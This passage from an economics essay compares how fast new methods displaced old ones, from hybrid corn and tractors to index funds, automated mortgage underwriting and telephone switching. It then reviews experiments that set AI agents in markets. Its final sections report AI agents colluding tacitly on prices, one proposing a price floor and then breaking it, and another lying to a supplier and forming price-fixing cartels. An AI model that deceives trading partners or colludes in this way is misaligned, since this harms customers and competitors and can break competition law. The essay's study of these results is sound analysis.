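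The calculation depends heavily on the price of corn. At the 80 cents a bushel that farmers got in the late 1920s, fewer than four extra bushels would have paid for the same seed. But Sutch's evidence on yields is more direct than the later estimates Griliches used, and it suggests that the yield advantage grew during adoption. The fast displacement in Iowa therefore does not reliably show what a constant 15 to 20 per cent advantage can do.

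Profit may not fully explain why some adopted later, either. *Technology Adoption From Hybrid Corn to Beta Blockers* compares American states and finds that some were consistently early to adopt new technologies, from hybrid corn and tractors to computers and heart attack treatments. The profitability of growing corn is unlikely to explain why the same states were also early to adopt heart attack treatments.

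### Tractors and horses

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that tractors provided 11 per cent of the horsepower on American farms in 1920, 40 per cent in 1930, 65 per cent in 1940, 88 per cent in 1950 and 97 per cent in 1960. This is a displacement rate of 0.14 a year. The share of farms with a tractor gives a lower rate, 0.11 a year from 1920 to 1959.

The tractor's advantage is hard to put in a single figure. Most studies have found little difference in cost between tractors and horses, and Olmstead and Rhode argue that we should expect this while tractors are replacing horses. Farmers keep working the horses they have as long as the horses earn more than their feed and care cost, so the price of horses falls until they are worth buying again. In real terms, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half of what it had in 1915. Tractors also freed land that had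 grown feed, which helped make feed cheaper. As a result, tractors on the Great Plains made horses more competitive in the South and delayed the switch to tractors there.

The decline in horse breeding was an earlier sign of the shift to tractors than the number of horses at work, because a horse works for many years. Breeders have little reason to raise a colt if doing so costs more than buying a grown horse. In the early 1920s, the price of horses fell sharply relative to the cost of raising them, and breeding fell with it, even though tractors still provided only a minority of farm horsepower.

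Early tractors also could not do everything a horse could. They were good at ploughing, but could not work between rows of growing corn until a suitable model appeared in 1924. Rubber tyres, introduced in 1932, made them better at hauling. In 1940, four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules as well. Most farms did not stop needing these animals completely until the early 1940s. AI agents might similarly work alongside people for a long time and then replace them quickly once the agents can do the last few tasks.

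Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, tested whether farmers were slow to adopt the tractor. In their model, farmers can rent any equipment and switch to the most profitable mix each year without delay. Given the actual wages, prices and quality of tractors, the model closely tracks the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. They chose some of the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so the real test is its fit in the years between.

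They explain the slow spread by two gradual changes. Their index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, and farm wages doubled in the 1940s, which made horses more expensive to use because they needed more labour than tractors. If wages had stayed at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30 per cent fewer tractors in the late 1950s. If quality had not improved, it predicts far fewer. Holding the price of horses constant made hardly any difference, which casts doubt on part of Olmstead and Rhode's explanation, although their argument also involves the price of feed.

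Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between the work of tractors and that of horses. With this elasticity, a constant 5 per cent cost advantage would raise the tractors' share only once, for example from 50 to 57 per cent. A displacement rate of 0.14 a year would require the cost of using tractors to fall by about 2.5 per cent a year relative to that of using horses. An apparently slow response to a fixed advantage could therefore be a quick response to a growing one. This matters for AI agents, whose costs and abilities may change much faster than those of tractors did.

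### Comparing the cases

The table gives the displacement rate for each case and how long the new firms or technology would take at that rate to grow from 1 to 50 per cent of the market. It also includes nuclear power, which stalled.

| Case | Edge | Period | Share of new firms or technology | Displacement rate per year | Time from 1 to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimills, US hot-rolled bar | 7.5% in total factor productivity | 1977–2002 | 24 to 81% | 0.10 | 44 years |
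| Firms with more than one shop, US retailing | 30 log points for national chains | 1977–2007 | 50 to 67% | 0.02 | 200 years |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | 7–9% in yield at first, 15–20% later | 1933–1943 | 0.7 to 99.5% | 1.0 | 4.5 years |
| Hybrid corn, whole US | As in Iowa, but with later starts | 1933–1960 | 0.1 to 96.3% | 0.38 | 12 years |
| Tractors, US farm horsepower | Small in most cost studies, but growing | 1920–1960 | 11 to 97% | 0.14 | 34 years |
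| Nuclear power, US electricity | Depended on expensive oil | 1971–1990 | Under 4 to about 20% | About 0.09, then zero | Stalled |

The size of the productivity advantage is a poor guide to how quickly change happened in these cases, since the slowest change had one of the largest advantages. Whether existing producers adopted the new method or lost business to competitors seems to matter more. Hybrid corn and tractors spread mainly because existing farmers adopted them, and both spread faster than minimills or retail chains, which had to take business from competitors. Nearly all farmers who adopted hybrid seed tried it on a small part of their land one spring and planted more the next year. An insurer can similarly try an AI agent on a few hundred claims first.

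Larger collections of cases show similar adoption speeds. Manuelli and Seshadri cite Grübler's study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their final level. Those times correspond to displacement rates of 0.15 to 0.29. Steam locomotives took 54 years, a rate of 0.08.

### Technologies that stalled

All these figures come from technologies that succeeded, so they are a biased guide to how a new technology will fare. Suppose ten technologies each have a 7.5 per cent edge, and one gains share at 0.10 a year while the other nine gain none. The average displacement rate is 0.01, but a historian who studies only the successful technology will report 0.10. Even Grübler's large sample has this problem, because an innovation that nobody adopts has no rise from 10 to 90 per cent to measure. A fair test would choose technologies with a measured edge before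 anyone knew which would spread.

Nuclear power once looked set to take over American electricity generation. Its share was less than 4 per cent in 1971, 11 per cent in 1980 and about 20 per cent in 1990. A substitution curve drawn through the 1971 and 1990 figures would have reached 50 per cent by about 2005. Instead, the share stayed at around 20 per cent. Nuclear power had an edge only while its competitors' fuel was expensive. Manuelli and Seshadri point out that its growth followed the rise in oil prices in the 1970s, and that the US stopped building reactors when oil became cheap again. The cost of storing radioactive waste also discouraged new plants.

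Hybrid corn stopped gaining share in some places even though it kept its yield advantage. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, its share levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent of corn acreage. Yields there were so low and uncertain that the extra crop paid for the seed only on the better or irrigated land. AI agents could reach a similar limit if they are expensive to set up, because a business that handles only a few claims a week might never recover the cost.

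Even in the successful cases, factors other than the edge contributed to displacement. Minimills benefited from expensive energy, hybrid corn from droughts and a government campaign, and tractors from rising wages. Dividing the displacement rate by the edge attributes all of these effects to the edge, so it probably overestimates how strongly market share responds to an edge.

These cases are also weak evidence about whether machines will take over decisions. Tractors replaced horses, but farmers still chose what to plant. Some people did lose decision-making roles, but they lost them to other people. Shopkeepers lost theirs when national chains put them out of business, and farmers who had taken pride in selecting their own seed had to leave that choice to seed companies.

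## Historical cases of human judgement being replaced

Stock-pickers, mortgage underwriters and floor traders were paid for their judgement, and a cheaper or faster method has since taken over much of the work in each trade. Telephone operators made few important decisions, but their case shows why a company may wait decades before using a machine that already works.

### Index funds and stock-pickers

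An actively managed fund employs people to choose its shares and bonds. An index fund buys whatever is on a published list, such as the 500 large American companies in the S&P 500, so nobody has to judge the companies. Fund companies began selling index mutual funds in the 1970s. In the 1990s they added index exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares.

The main advantage of index funds is their low fees. In 2000, investors in active equity mutual funds paid an average of 1.06 per cent of their assets a year, compared with 0.27 per cent in index funds, according to *US Fund Expenses and Fees* (2026) from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association. By 2025 the figures had fallen to 0.64 and 0.05 per cent, narrowing the gap from 0.79 to 0.59 percentage points. A gap of this size is hard to notice in any one year, but it compounds. If $10,000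 earns 7 per cent a year before fees for 30 years, an investor paying the fees of 2000 ends up with about $70,600 in the index fund and $56,500 in the active one.

The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that active investors as a whole cannot make up for their higher fees by choosing better investments. All investors together own the market and earn its return. Index investors earn that return before costs, so everyone else must also earn it on average before costs. Active funds as a group can beat index funds only at the expense of other active investors, such as people who trade on their own account. The fee gap is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how far the average active fund falls behind index funds, although some funds do much better than average.

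Index funds' share of the assets in American long-term funds, which exclude money market funds, rose from 19 per cent in 2010 to 28 per cent in 2015, 40 per cent in 2020 and 52 per cent in 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute's *US-Registered Investment Companies* (2026). By June 2026 it was 54 per cent, based on totals in the institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026).

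The log-odds of this share rose by about 0.10 a year in each of the three five-year periods, the same displacement rate as for minimills in steel bar. Extending the line backwards puts the share at 1 per cent in about 1979, a few years after the first index mutual funds opened, though their early growth may have been less steady. The figures show no clear sign of the rise slowing so far. It might slow eventually, because with fewer people researching companies, mispriced shares could become easier to find and stock-picking more profitable.

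Index funds gained market share mainly because investors moved their savings, rather than because lower fees let the funds keep more of each year's return. The fee gap between active and index funds averaged roughly 0.7 percentage points between 2010 and 2025. If investors had never moved any money, that advantage would have taken about 650 years to lift index funds from 1 to 50 per cent of the market. The actual shift was about 15 times as fast. In every year after 2005, investors took more money out of active domestic equity mutual funds than they put in.

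The edge was small compared with the savings in the fund (0.59 per cent in 2025) but large compared with the price of the service (92 per cent). An AI purchasing agent could likewise cost a tenth of a human buyer's salary while saving the company much less than 1 per cent of what it spends on supplies.

Investors themselves decided to switch, but often with professional advice. In 2025, 68 per cent of the households that owned mutual funds outside workplace retirement plans held them through a broker, adviser or similar professional. Funds used to pay many of these professionals out of charges to investors, which gave them a reason to recommend funds that paid well. A fund that charges 0.05 per cent can pay them very little. Many advisers now charge their clients directly, and workplace retirement plans have also favoured funds without sales charges. The share of long-term mutual fund sales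 going to such funds rose from 46 per cent in 2000 to 92 per cent in 2025. The move away from sales charges removed an obstacle to index funds, but we can't tell how much of their growth it caused.

Active managers responded by cutting their fees. Their share of long-term fund assets fell from 81 to 48 per cent between 2010 and 2025, but total assets grew so much that the amount they managed rose from $8 trillion to almost $18 trillion.

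Index funds have a much smaller share of the stock market than of the fund market. They held almost two-thirds of the assets in domestic equity funds in June 2026, but at the end of 2025 they held 19 per cent of the value of American shares. Active funds held 11 per cent. The rest belonged to pension funds, hedge funds, individuals and others.

Someone still has to decide how an index fund votes at the shareholder meetings of the companies it owns shares in, and funds normally leave this to the firm that manages them. The five largest fund companies managed 35 per cent of fund assets in 2005 and 58 per cent in 2025, partly because index funds became popular. As stock-picking declined, voting power became concentrated in fewer firms.

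### Mortgage underwriting

In the early 1990s, an American who applied for a mortgage usually had to wait for an underwriter to read the file. According to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, underwriters applied fixed limits, for example on the share of income that would go on repayments. If an application failed one limit but looked strong in other ways, they used their own judgement. Few borrowers default, so an underwriter had little chance to learn which of these judgements were wrong.

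Lenders first tried to write the underwriters' reasoning into software. In 1993 Countrywide, a large lender, introduced a program based on the decisions of expert underwriters. These programs were fast and consistent, but they reproduced the experts' reasoning whether or not it was sound, and by 1995 people in the industry seriously doubted their accuracy. Analysts succeeded with a different approach. They used records of past loans to estimate which features of an application predicted default, without trying to copy how underwriters thought.

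Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, put the results of its analysis on a one-page worksheet. Each feature of a loan added or subtracted risk units, and a loan with a total of 15 or less qualified. A borrower with a 10 per cent deposit and debt payments above half of their income gets 30 units for the payments, but an excellent credit score takes off 16, so the loan passes with 14. A borrower with a mediocre credit score gets 17 units for that alone and fails, even if debt payments take less than a third of their income. Human underwriters usually tried to keep these payments below 36 per cent of income, so on that measure they would have preferred the second borrower.

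Freddie Mac then compared the worksheet with human underwriters, using about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender through an affordable housing programme. Staff scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method approved about half of the loans, but often not the same ones. In the first three years of the loans, borrowers who failed the worksheet fell 30 days behind nine times as often as those who passed, and their foreclosure rate was almost three times as high. Loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they approved, and John Straka, who described the comparison in 2000, likened the underwriters' ratings to coin flips.

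The sample probably makes underwriters look worse than they were in ordinary work, because the lender had already approved all the loans. It contained none of the hopeless applications that any underwriter would refuse. The results also come from Freddie Mac, which was selling a program based on the same methods.

That program, Loan Prospector, came out in 1995 after a 1994 trial with lenders. In *Automated Underwriting*, Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) compare underwriters' decisions on a sample of loans with those that two versions of the program would have made. The underwriters had approved 52 per cent, and those borrowers fell 90 days behind slightly more often than the average for the whole sample. The 1995 version would have approved 45 per cent, with a delinquency rate about a fifth of the average. The 2000 version would have approved 87 per cent, with a rate still 30 per cent below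 average.

Automated underwriting therefore had a large advantage in accuracy from the start, but it did not save much money at first. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in late 1995, and one lender told a trade journal that the program did not seem to save any money. By 2003, Fannie Mae estimated that automated underwriting saved up to $1,500 a loan.

Automated underwriting programs cut decision times from days or weeks to minutes. But *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) found that the programs shortened the average wait between application and closing by only about four days. Underwriting is one of many steps in buying or refinancing a house, and the other steps took as long as before. Rejected applicants gained more, because lenders using Loan Prospector turned them down 11 days sooner.

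Adoption was quick once it got going. In the first half of 1997, lenders used Loan Prospector or Fannie Mae's program, Desktop Underwriter, for less than a quarter of eligible loans. By 2000 the share was 56 per cent, a displacement rate of roughly 0.4 a year, or four times that of index funds. It then levelled off at around 60 per cent, partly because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac let some large lenders use other programs. *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the credit blog Credit Slips, also counts those programs and puts the automated share at about two-thirds of all home mortgages by 2002.

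Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could speed up adoption because they decided which loans to buy. In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to lenders encouraging them to use credit scores, and within months Fannie Mae recommended the same cut-offs. If Freddie Mac's program, Loan Prospector, rated a loan "accept", the company would buy it without further analysis. The program also accepted some loans that human underwriters normally had to reject, including a few to borrowers whose debt payments took up to 72 per cent of their income. The formula was secret, so lenders that wanted to sell such loans had to use the program. Many also used it for loans they did not plan to sell to either company, because an "accept" showed that a loan met the industry's usual standard.

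The two companies slowed adoption in one respect, because neither accepted the other's ratings. A lender that sold to both had to pay for two programs or choose one. Usage finally rose sharply in 1998, when a fall in interest rates led many homeowners to refinance. In earlier refinancing waves, lenders had needed to hire many underwriters at short notice.

Underwriters kept the harder cases. Loan Prospector rated most applications either "accept" or "caution", and a person reviewed the ones marked "caution". As late as 2006, lenders typically underwrote subprime loans to borrowers with poor credit by hand. But each new version of the program left less for people to do. Gates and colleagues ran old and new versions on applications from 2002. Among low- and moderate-income households, the 1995 version would have left 48 per cent of cases to people, and the 2002 version 17 per cent. So underwriters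 could lose about two-thirds of their remaining decisions through software updates, without their employer deciding to reduce their role.

The change also affected who could borrow and how much. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the old rules, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could isolate the effect of the new rules by comparing its first users with those of Loan Prospector. Lenders with the new rules made about 10 per cent more loans that were large relative to the borrower's income, and house prices rose faster where these lenders had a larger market share. House prices in different counties also moved together more closely when lenders there relied on the same program. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that an earlier conclusion by Foote and colleagues, that the technology had little effect on house prices, rested partly on the assumption that lenders adopted it immediately.

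### Electronic trading and the exchange floor

On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, traders called specialists organised the auction in each stock and quoted prices at which they would trade. Floor brokers used their discretion to fill large orders a little at a time, to avoid moving the price. Part of the floor's advantage came from exchange procedures that let floor traders act last, after seeing orders from outside, so they could take the profitable trades and leave the rest.

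In 2005 a trade on the exchange took 14 seconds, compared with a second or less on competing electronic markets, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. The delay often did not benefit the customer. The trade publication Markets Media gives the example of an investor who wants to buy 100 shares at the advertised price and has no use for an auction.

In 2005 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation NMS, which generally required traders to respect the best price on any market but let them ignore markets that took more than a second to respond. This made the New York exchange's delay much more damaging, because the exchange could now lose a trade even when it offered the best price.

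The exchange's managers were also struggling with the number of orders. They concluded that a larger floor would cost too much and that no clerk could type 20 keystrokes a second. In August 2004, while Regulation NMS was still a proposal, they proposed the Hybrid Market, a system that dropped the auction requirement for orders customers wanted to trade electronically. It took more than two years to build. WatersTechnology's *NYSE Hybrid Shrinks Turnaround Time* reported that in the first phase, the average order took nine seconds instead of 14, and electronic trading made up 15 per cent of the total. Specialists took part in 7.5 per cent of trading, down from 8 per cent.

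*Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) studied the full introduction of the faster system at the end of 2006, which cut the time for a market order from 10 seconds to less than one. The change raised one important cost of trading, the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the prices at which traders offer to buy and to sell. A trader with fresh news could now buy at an old price before whoever had quoted it could change it, so people who quoted prices protected themselves with a wider gap. Prices also became more accurate. Spreads narrowed over the longer move from manual to electronic trading, but the exchange adopted the faster system even though it widened them at first.

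Brokerage firms replaced much of the floor brokers' work with programs that break up a large order and choose the time, price and size of each trade. Investors still decided which shares they wanted, but fewer paid a person to judge how to buy them.

### Telephone operators

Mechanical switching, which connects telephone calls without an operator, dates from 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital and capable managers, made its own equipment, and was already testing automatic switching in the 1900s. The potential saving was also large, because by the 1920s AT&T was the largest US employer and operators were more than half of its workforce.

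One obstacle was that AT&T had built the rest of its business around telephone operators. Their work affected how it billed customers, set prices, kept accounts and laid out its equipment. Before it could install machines that connected calls, AT&T had to redesign many of these activities and adapt the machines to fit them.

The other obstacle was that machines paid off only in large markets. A network of 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, and one of 100,000 has about 5 billion. Connecting calls by hand therefore became much harder as a city's network grew. Machines kept the cost from rising so quickly, but they saved very little in a small town. They spread to smaller places only as the equipment improved and the towns grew. Around 1940, a congressional hearing considered the prospect that the whole network would be mechanical within a few years, but the change took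 almost forty years.

In cities where AT&T had adopted mechanical switching, it employed fewer operators but more engineers, mechanics, managers and service inspectors, and each manager supervised fewer people.

Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared cities that automated their telephone exchanges at different times to study the effects on young women, who did most of the operators' work. Automation eliminated most of these jobs, but it did not reduce overall employment among the young women who reached working age later. More of them went into office and service jobs, including some new kinds of work. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. Employment figures for young women as a group would not have shown most of this harm.

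### What set the pace

| Case | Edge | Who decided to switch | Speed | What people did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index funds | Fees lower by 0.6 to 0.8% of assets a year | Investors, often with advisers | 19 to 52% of fund assets in 15 years | Managed the remaining active funds for lower fees |
| Automated underwriting | A fifth of the delinquency rate on approved loans in one test | Lenders, encouraged by two large buyers | Under 25% to 56% of eligible loans in about three years | Reviewed the harder cases |
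| Electronic trading in New York | Under 1 second a trade instead of 10 to 14 | The exchange, while a new federal rule was in preparation | More than two years to build the system | Chose investments but left more of the trading to programs |
| Mechanical telephone switching | Large in cities, small elsewhere | One company | 59 years from the first installation to the last | Later entrants found other work, but many operators did worse |

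In mortgages and share trading, the speed of change depended partly on gatekeepers, organisations whose rules determine whether others can use a method or profit from it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had this power because they bought so many loans, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had it by law. Their rules created sharp thresholds. A lender either could or could not sell a loan, and under Regulation NMS an exchange that took two seconds was no better protected than one that took 14. Index funds had no single gatekeeper and spread about a quarter as fast as automated underwriting, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the lack of a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers can also hold a new method back, as the New York exchange did while it insisted on auctions.

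The number of decisions also mattered. In betting markets, frequent bets let a small advantage add up sooner, whereas organisations often automated when people could no longer keep up with the volume. Lenders became interested in automated underwriting after the refinancing wave of 1992 and 1993, when borrowers struggled to get a lender on the phone and approved loans took an average of two months to close. The New York exchange automated when its clerks were struggling to keep up with orders, and AT&T had its strongest reason to automate in large cities, where switchboards had become bottlenecks. AI agents could cause similar overload by letting people submit far more insurance claims or job applications, and the staff who assess them may then need agents to cope.

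People also switch sooner when they can see which method works better. With loans, 700 cases and three years were enough. Stock-picking is much harder to judge. If a fund trails its index by an average of 0.8 points a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points, an investor would need about 150 years of results to be reasonably sure that the fund was worse. But anyone can compare fees, and investors seem to take them into account. Even among actively managed equity mutual funds, the cheapest quarter held 73 per cent of the money in 2025. Many business decisions, such as whom to hire or which product to launch, are also hard to judge. Firms might therefore hand them to AI agents because the agents are cheap, long before anyone knows whether the agents make better decisions.

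Reorganisation costs best explain why AT&T was so slow to replace its telephone operators. Lenders that adopted underwriting programs could keep most of their process, because a program received an application and returned a rating, much as an underwriter did. Even then, some lenders made little use of the programs at first because the programs did not connect to the lenders' other computer systems. Replacing a manager whose decisions affect budgets, schedules and staff in several departments would probably be more like replacing telephone operators. But AT&T had a monopoly for most of this period, so it had little reason to fear a competitor that used machines from the beginning. In a competitive market, a new firm could organise itself around AI agents from the start and avoid most of the cost of reorganising.

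## Experiments that set AI agents against people and each other

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put AI agents in small markets with people or with other agents. Because researchers can decide who does the work in an experiment and what buyers know about it, the results give more direct estimates of how large an agent's advantage is and what the agent gains from it. Historical cases show how long a change took but rarely give a clean measure of the advantage behind it.

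### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games to test whether people still add anything once AI can do the programming. Their three studies involved 1,025 Americans and more than 1,600 games. In the first study, 296 participants each designed three games. For each one, they started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and improved it by sending three messages to an AI coding agent, playing the latest version before each message. For comparison, a language model designed games by sending the same coding agent a single message, without playing the game.

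The same participants then became buyers. Each tried the original game and another participant's new version, then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play the new version for at least a minute instead of the original. A spinner picked a random price, and they bought the new version only if it cost less than their stated maximum, so they had no reason to misstate it. Human designers received the amount their buyer had stated.

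Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. That is an advantage of 24 log points, nearly five times that of the AI-run claims processor. But offers varied so much that the gap was only 0.31 standard deviations. If offers were normally distributed, a randomly chosen offer for an AI-designed game would exceed a randomly chosen offer for a human-designed one about 59 per cent of the time.

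Professionals did better than amateurs but still lost to the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and had 549 new buyers value their games. The AI led by 0.16 standard deviations, which would put its offer ahead about 55 per cent of the time. Buyers rated its games as more fun, more polished and more creative. This may simply be because the AI produced more ideas. Its one message averaged 235 words, while the professionals' messages for each game totalled 89 words and the amateurs' 60.

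Conlon and Schwardmann found no group of outstanding human designers, although one might expect hundreds of designers to produce more varied games than one model answering the same request, and therefore better games at the very top. In the simulation by Zhong and colleagues, variety eventually put people who did most of their own work ahead, but only after many generations of learning from the best. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had nothing comparable, though some participants watched the AI design a game before making their next one. Their later games were more creative and more polished, but still sold for less than the AI's.

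Designers did not expect this. Amateurs predicted that the AI's game would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing the game. Managers who overrate their own staff in the same way might put off adopting agents for years and then switch after a single demonstration.

The experiment also tested whether customers will pay extra for human work, which could protect people even where agents do better. Buyers who did not know who had designed a game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance. Without a label, buyers could not tell the two apart, putting the probability that a person had designed the game at 59 per cent for the AI's games and 58 per cent for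 the human ones.

A game that lasts a minute is a good test for cheap products that buyers can judge quickly. It is a much weaker guide to buildings or business plans, whose faults may take years to appear, or to services where customers value a long relationship with one person. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about superstar markets such as music and books. Each buyer valued at most four games, so the study could not show whether people would tire of AI designs that resemble each other. It also did not measure market share, because buyers compared each new game with the plain original and never chose between a person's game and the AI's.

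### A market made up of AI agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) measured market share in markets with no human participants. Each market had 20 agents that ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to an agent before every task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic question with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong. Each agent started with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. A new agent then replaced it, using a reworded copy of the system prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

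The agents never learned how the market paid them or how well they were doing, so they could not plan. They were like Alchian's travellers, who picked their roads blindly and got through only if there were petrol stations along the way.

One version of the market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. The other version had no fines but charged agents one unit for every token they wrote. Tokens per answer fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Late in the first market, agents had instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while agents in the second had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator".

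Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without payments, in which chance alone decided which agents disappeared and which ones the newcomers copied. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but the rewording may have favoured careful instructions, so selection may not explain the whole increase to 94 per cent. Selection does seem to explain the fall to 10 per cent, because accuracy moved in the opposite direction in the version without payments.

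One family of agents took over fast because the token market bankrupted most agents quickly. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote fewer than 100 could survive indefinitely. About two of the 20 agents failed each round, so each run had roughly 50 replacements. Newcomers copied only the top five agents, so once one family held all five places, every newcomer belonged to it. By the end, the leading founder's descendants made up 93 per cent of the agents on average, and all of them in eight of the ten runs.

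The leading family grew from one agent in 20 to 93 per cent in 25 rounds, a displacement rate of about 0.22 per round. If a round took a month, that would be 2.7 a year, compared with 1.0 for hybrid corn in Iowa. Some of this growth was luck, since the leading family can be identified only afterwards. Even in the version without payments, the leading family ended up with 32 per cent. In the market that fined wrong answers, it had only 47 per cent, because fewer agents failed and several families were accurate enough to survive.

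The experiment is closer to what could happen among agents inside one company than to competition between firms, which usually take much longer than five rounds of business to fail and whose methods are harder to copy than a paragraph of instructions. A company could run many versions of an agent, drop the unprofitable ones every week and copy the best. Within months, this could change how the company makes thousands of decisions, without any manager choosing the new method or the company's market share changing.

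The token market also shows that competition rewards what customers pay for, which may differ from what they want. The market didn't penalise correct answers, but this model mostly got its answers right by writing out the working, so agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. An insurer that pays a fixed fee per claim and rarely checks the results would create a similar market, and the most careless processor might gain share. A market where customers check some of the work would fall somewhere between the two markets, but Pilgrim and colleagues did not test one that rewarded both accuracy and low token use.

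### Bargaining

A better negotiator can find deals that are worth more to everyone, or take a larger share of each deal's value. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) mostly shows the second effect. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told an AI what belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy, and agents then haggled for them without asking for approval. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

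For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more than Haiku agents when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap was 12 or 13 per cent of the average price, which was about $20. People with an Opus agent also completed about two more deals than those with a Haiku agent. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but only $18.63 from Opus buyers, so much of the advantage would disappear if everyone used the stronger model.

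People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If they had chosen at random, 17 or more would have preferred Opus about one time in six.

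An advantage that customers cannot see may win little market share, but it still shifts money to whoever has it. A company that makes thousands of purchases a year could gradually fall behind a competitor with a better purchasing agent, and its managers might blame the market. Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, studied the other kind of gain, where better offers increase the total that players can share. Three players trade coloured chips that each of them values differently, without knowing the others' values. In an earlier study of the same game, groups of people achieved 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain. Groups of only AI agents achieved 59.5 per cent in simulation. People tended to make cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip, which seemed fair but missed much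 of the possible gain.

### Agents that set output and prices

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) found that AI agents may compete less hard when they face each other. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. The usual benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, at which no firm could earn more by changing only its own output. An agent based on GPT-4 settled close to this benchmark when its rival was a program that always played the equilibrium or always responded optimally to the previous round.

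Two GPT-4 agents, by contrast, produced less than the benchmark and kept prices high in nine runs of 300 rounds each. Average prices ranged from 10 to more than 80 per cent above the benchmark, and at times prices were more than double the benchmark. In a market of five firms, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the benchmark. The smallest firm, which started with 5 per cent of the market, expanded while the larger ones held back, and its profit rose to more than double the benchmark level.

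Deshpande and Jacobson call this tacit collusion, or coordination without an agreement. They argue that the agents could have competed, because a simple optimising program would have reached the benchmark in about three steps from any point in the two-firm runs. This shows that the benchmark was within reach, but not that GPT-4 deliberately avoided it. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the five-firm market was run only three times.

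If agents keep prices up, they will protect their weaker competitors. A firm run by people with 5 per cent higher costs can survive when prices are 12 per cent above the benchmark. But this protection could end suddenly. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the agents of the two largest firms with programs that always responded optimally, prices fell almost to the benchmark.

### Running a small business

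Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, has agents run a business in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the second version, a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model must manage stock and prices, negotiate with suppliers and deal with disruptions, and its score is the average of five runs. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, the best result up to then.

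An AI agent that manages one vending machine well may not beat other agents in competition. In a separate test that month, three models ran competing machines at the same location and could email each other. TechFeed reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The gap between the first two is small enough to be luck. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

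Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but deceived others less and joined fewer price cartels. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later model, Claude Fable 5, returning to some of the old tactics. It lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Vending-Bench scores agents only on the money they make, so an owner who chose the highest scorer could get an agent that breaks competition law.

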